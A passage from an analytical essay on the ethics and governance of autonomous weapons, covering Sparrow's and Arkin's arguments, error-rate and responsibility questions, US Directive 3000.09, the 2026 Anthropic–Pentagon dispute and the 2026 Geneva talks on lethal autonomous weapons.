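Robert Sparrow doubts that machines can recognise surrender, but he doesn't think this rules out autonomous weapons everywhere. In *Robots and Respect* (2016), he wrote that the ethical case for autonomous targeting in certain restricted domains was stronger than critics had usually admitted. There are few civilians under the sea or high in the air, and a submarine crew has little practical way to surrender to a torpedo, so the torpedo's inability to recognise surrender matters little.

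This restricts where a weapon may attack, whereas the Red Cross restricts what it may attack. In the vehicle task, a limit on place alone would let the weapon attack any truck in a cleared valley, including one that had strayed in. A limit on target type alone would let it attack a tank in a city, even with families in the flats above. Using both limits would prevent some of the attacks that either would allow on its own.

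The weakness of Sparrow's approach is that domains don't stay free of civilians. Merchant ships share the sea with warships, and Iran Air 655 was flying over a naval battle. A domain is safe only if somebody keeps checking it, so its safety depends on a commander and his sensors as much as on geography. Sparrow still thought even the restricted uses would be wrong, because a soldier owes his enemy a kind of respect that he can't show through a machine that chooses the targets.

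### Comparing machines with soldiers

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has argued since the 2000s that robots could eventually behave more humanely in battle than people. A robot can hold its fire until it is sure, and it doesn't panic or take revenge. Arkin cites a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that they should treat civilians with dignity and respect. About a tenth admitted mistreating civilians or unnecessarily damaging their property.

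Heller's criticism of the ideal soldier as a standard supports the same conclusion. If a machine makes fewer wrongful attacks than the tired recruit who would otherwise be there, insisting on the recruit means more people die. McChrystal's remark strengthens this argument, since human performance at checkpoints is very poor.

The principle is hard to reject, but nobody has yet shown that it applies. The comparison Trabucco and Heller proposed, in which people and machines do the same tasks, would also need the share of hostile people to be the same for both. Published tests of classifiers on simulated flights are far from meeting these conditions.

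An army that can build a good classifier can also give it to a soldier as a warning light, so an autonomous weapon should be compared with a soldier who has the same software, rather than one without it. The soldier may trust the light too much, and in Pacholska's second scenario the sentries made the same mistake as the system, but a soldier can also ask the driver a question.

Error rates can also mislead because the number of wrongful deaths depends on how widely a weapon is used. Suppose soldiers wrongly shoot 10 people in 10,000 encounters, and a machine has half that error rate. Because machines are cheap and don't get tired, the army posts them at four times as many places, where they wrongly shoot 20 people in 40,000 encounters. More people die despite the lower error rate, unless the extra posts also prevent killings. Copies of one program will also all misread a machete in the same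 way, while soldiers' mistakes vary.

Arkin accepted some of this and has supported a moratorium on such weapons until they meet a high standard, but he has opposed a permanent ban. His position is sensible as long as someone other than the manufacturer decides when the weapons have met the standard.

### Tactics but not strategy

Payne's best argument for delegating tactics but not strategy is that machines act faster than people. This argument is strongest when missiles or swarms of drones arrive together, and machines' record in interception and close pursuit supports it.

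The division is of little use, though, for deciding which lethal decisions to delegate. All four tasks in the table are tactical, but one requires no inference about a mind, while the task of the gun at the checkpoint consists almost entirely of such inference. A rule that allowed machines to handle tactics would allow both.

A small decision, such as firing at one aircraft, can also start a crisis between two governments, as the Vincennes crew's decision might have. Payne himself wanted machines to wait for human guidance in some tactical dilemmas, so his argument relies on a different distinction, between decisions that depend on what someone intends to do and decisions that don't.

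### Objections that better modelling would not remove

Part of the case against these weapons would disappear if machines became excellent at inferring beliefs and intentions. A weapon that could tell a lookout from a boy phoning his mother, or recognize an improvised surrender, would resolve most of the Red Cross's concern about wounded and surrendering soldiers. The base-rate problem would shrink too, though false alarms would still have to be extremely rare in a town where one person in 500 is hostile.

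Another objection is based on dignity. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on executions, argued in 2013 that machines have neither morality nor mortality and so should not have the power of life and death over people. On this view, it is wrong to kill someone because a program matched them to a target profile, even if the match was correct.

Defenders answer that an artillery shell doesn't consider its victims either. The gunner who fires it may never see them, yet few people think he violates their dignity in a way that a rifleman doesn't. A supporter of Heyns can say that the gunner at least decided to shell that place, knowing who was likely to be there. But a commander who sends an autonomous weapon against a tank column makes the same kind of decision. The objection is much stronger where the machine picks out individuals, as in the town. If the requirement is that a person's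 situation be taken into account before he is killed, a machine with a good theory of mind might meet it better than a shell. If a fellow human has to make the choice, improving the machine won't help. People disagree about which of these is required, and experiments can't settle it.

It seems fair to blame a commander for deaths caused by an autonomous weapon that he knew was a poor classifier. Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) argues that when an autonomous weapon commits what would be a war crime, it is unfair to blame the programmer or the commander, who didn't choose the act, and pointless to blame the machine. But a commander who sends a poor classifier into the town, knowing the figures, can expect it to flag 49 harmless people in every 1,000, so he can't claim that their deaths surprised him.

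The responsibility gap Sparrow describes becomes harder to close as autonomous weapons become more accurate. If a weapon wrongly kills one person in a million encounters, for reasons nobody anticipated, no one was reckless and perhaps no one has committed a crime. A state can still accept liability and pay compensation, as states sometimes do after accidents, which may or may not be enough for the victims' families.

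Better modelling could also create new problems. A commander can foresee how a weapon that attacks only tanks will behave. A weapon that weighs what each person seems to believe will respond to details the commander never sees, so the commander may be less able to predict what it will do even as its average performance improves. A machine that is good at inferring people's beliefs and intentions would also be very useful to a police state.

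### American policy and the AI companies

The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, updated in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each attack, and it doesn't prohibit weapons that target people. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive this requirement when the military need is urgent.

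The exemptions from that review are close to the first row of the task table. They include weapons that defend a staffed base or a crewed ship against attacks that come too fast or in too great a number, provided that an operator supervises them and they fire only at materiel (equipment rather than people). The exemption would cover the gun on the guards' roof when it shot at drones under a guard's supervision, but not if the guards wanted it to shoot at the man flying them.

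U.S. officials have meanwhile pressed for faster adoption. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, cites the 2025 National Security Strategy, which promises American dominance in autonomous weapons, and a January 2026 memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on accelerating military AI. In the memo, Hegseth told the department to write contracts that let it use AI for any lawful purpose.

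That conflicted with limits some developers had set, though these limits had already been loosening. OpenAI dropped its general ban on military use in 2024, and Google withdrew a pledge not to build AI for weapons in 2025. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had military contracts but refused to drop its exceptions for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that current AI systems were not reliable enough to run such weapons, but he acknowledged that the weapons might one day be necessary for national defence.

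The Pentagon argued that the law and elected officials, rather than a supplier, should decide how the armed forces use what they buy. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued, and two courts issued different preliminary rulings in March and April.

OpenAI made an agreement with the Pentagon during the dispute. Under the wording OpenAI published, the department may not use OpenAI's models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The limit sounds like Anthropic's exception but is weaker, because the directive cited in the agreement leaves so much to the commander's judgement. A later policy change could weaken the limit further unless the contract is tied to the older version.

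The Pentagon has a fair point that it is odd for companies to settle the rules of war. But Amodei's objection was about how his company's model fails, and a developer usually knows more about that than its customer does. A better model could remove this objection, but not the argument from dignity.

### What governments agreed in Geneva

International talks on autonomous weapons have taken place mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026, a group of governmental experts worked on "elements" that a future agreement might contain, without deciding whether the agreement would be binding.

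In March 2026 the delegations were still far apart. According to *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), from the Lieber Institute at West Point, several states wanted binding language requiring "context-appropriate human judgment and control". The delegations nevertheless adopted their report by consensus in early September. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* described the text as non-binding and reported that the United States had sought flexibility on human judgment.

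The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised the result a few days later at a meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The elements describe what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon and affirm that the law of war applies. They call for "control and human judgment" to ensure that users comply with that law, and specify how to exercise both. They also cover accountability and precautions such as testing. People must be able to understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect.

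In den Bosch explained, in a United Nations transcript from the last evening, that a system counts as an autonomous weapon if it can select and engage targets itself, whatever its designers intended. He also recorded an understanding that when the people planning an attack pick out a particular enemy formation, they have chosen a specific group. If they instead give the weapon a category and it decides which objects in that category to attack, it still meets the description. For example, a commander who sends a weapon against six tanks he has found at a crossroads has chosen a specific group, whereas one who tells it to look for tanks lets the weapon decide which ones to attack.

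The phrase "control and human judgment" was contentious. Earlier drafts had "human judgement and control". On the scheduled last day, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged delegates to attach the word "human" to both nouns, presumably because a machine can also exercise control. According to another United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the older wording but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

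Turkey put a narrower reading on record, saying that the phrase created no new legal standard and didn't require constant, direct control at every phase. In its view, a weapon could carry out autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human had authorised earlier. On that reading, a commander satisfies the requirement by setting the place, time and target type. That is reasonable when the target is a missile or a column of tanks, because those limits settle most of what the law requires the commander to find out. They settle very little at the checkpoint, where the commander could meet the requirement by authorising the mission and still leave the weapon to judge the driver.

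One delegation offered a more useful test in a discussion of whether weapons must be "predictable" and "explainable". According to a United Nations transcript, it said a system should be predictable and explainable enough to inform the human judgement. A commander can't judge whether to send a weapon into a town if nobody can tell him how many harmless people it will flag there.

The elements left out much of what the Red Cross wanted. Its August working paper had praised the draft's ban on weapons whose effects users can't anticipate and limit, but objected that the draft no longer restricted weapons to military objectives by nature and didn't prohibit targeting people. With a day and a half to go, the chair told delegates he had also removed a paragraph because they couldn't agree on whether to use "shall", which sounded like treaty language, or "should", which might dilute existing duties.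 Austria and Brazil regretted the loss, according to the transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Austria later complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

Delegates disagreed about what should come next. Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, that the weapons could reduce harm, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. Austria answered that another round of discussion would resolve nothing and asked for negotiations on a protocol. Stop Killer Robots (2026) had reported in August that more than 70 states were ready to negotiate from the group's text. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Stop Killer Robots and Amnesty International, called for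 a one-year mandate to negotiate prohibitions on some of these weapons and regulation of the rest.

Governments at the treaty's Review Conference, which meets every five years, agreed in November 2026 to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, but they didn't commit to making it binding (*Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, Associated Press, in the Los Angeles Times, 2026). Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations on rules, but their proposal failed. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language.

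Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement but conceded that it could also be seen as falling short, since Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement that year. The new mandate gives governments two more years to decide whether a commander can exercise human judgement entirely in advance, and for which targets. Decisions still require consensus, so the states that most want to avoid restrictions will be able to block any agreement.
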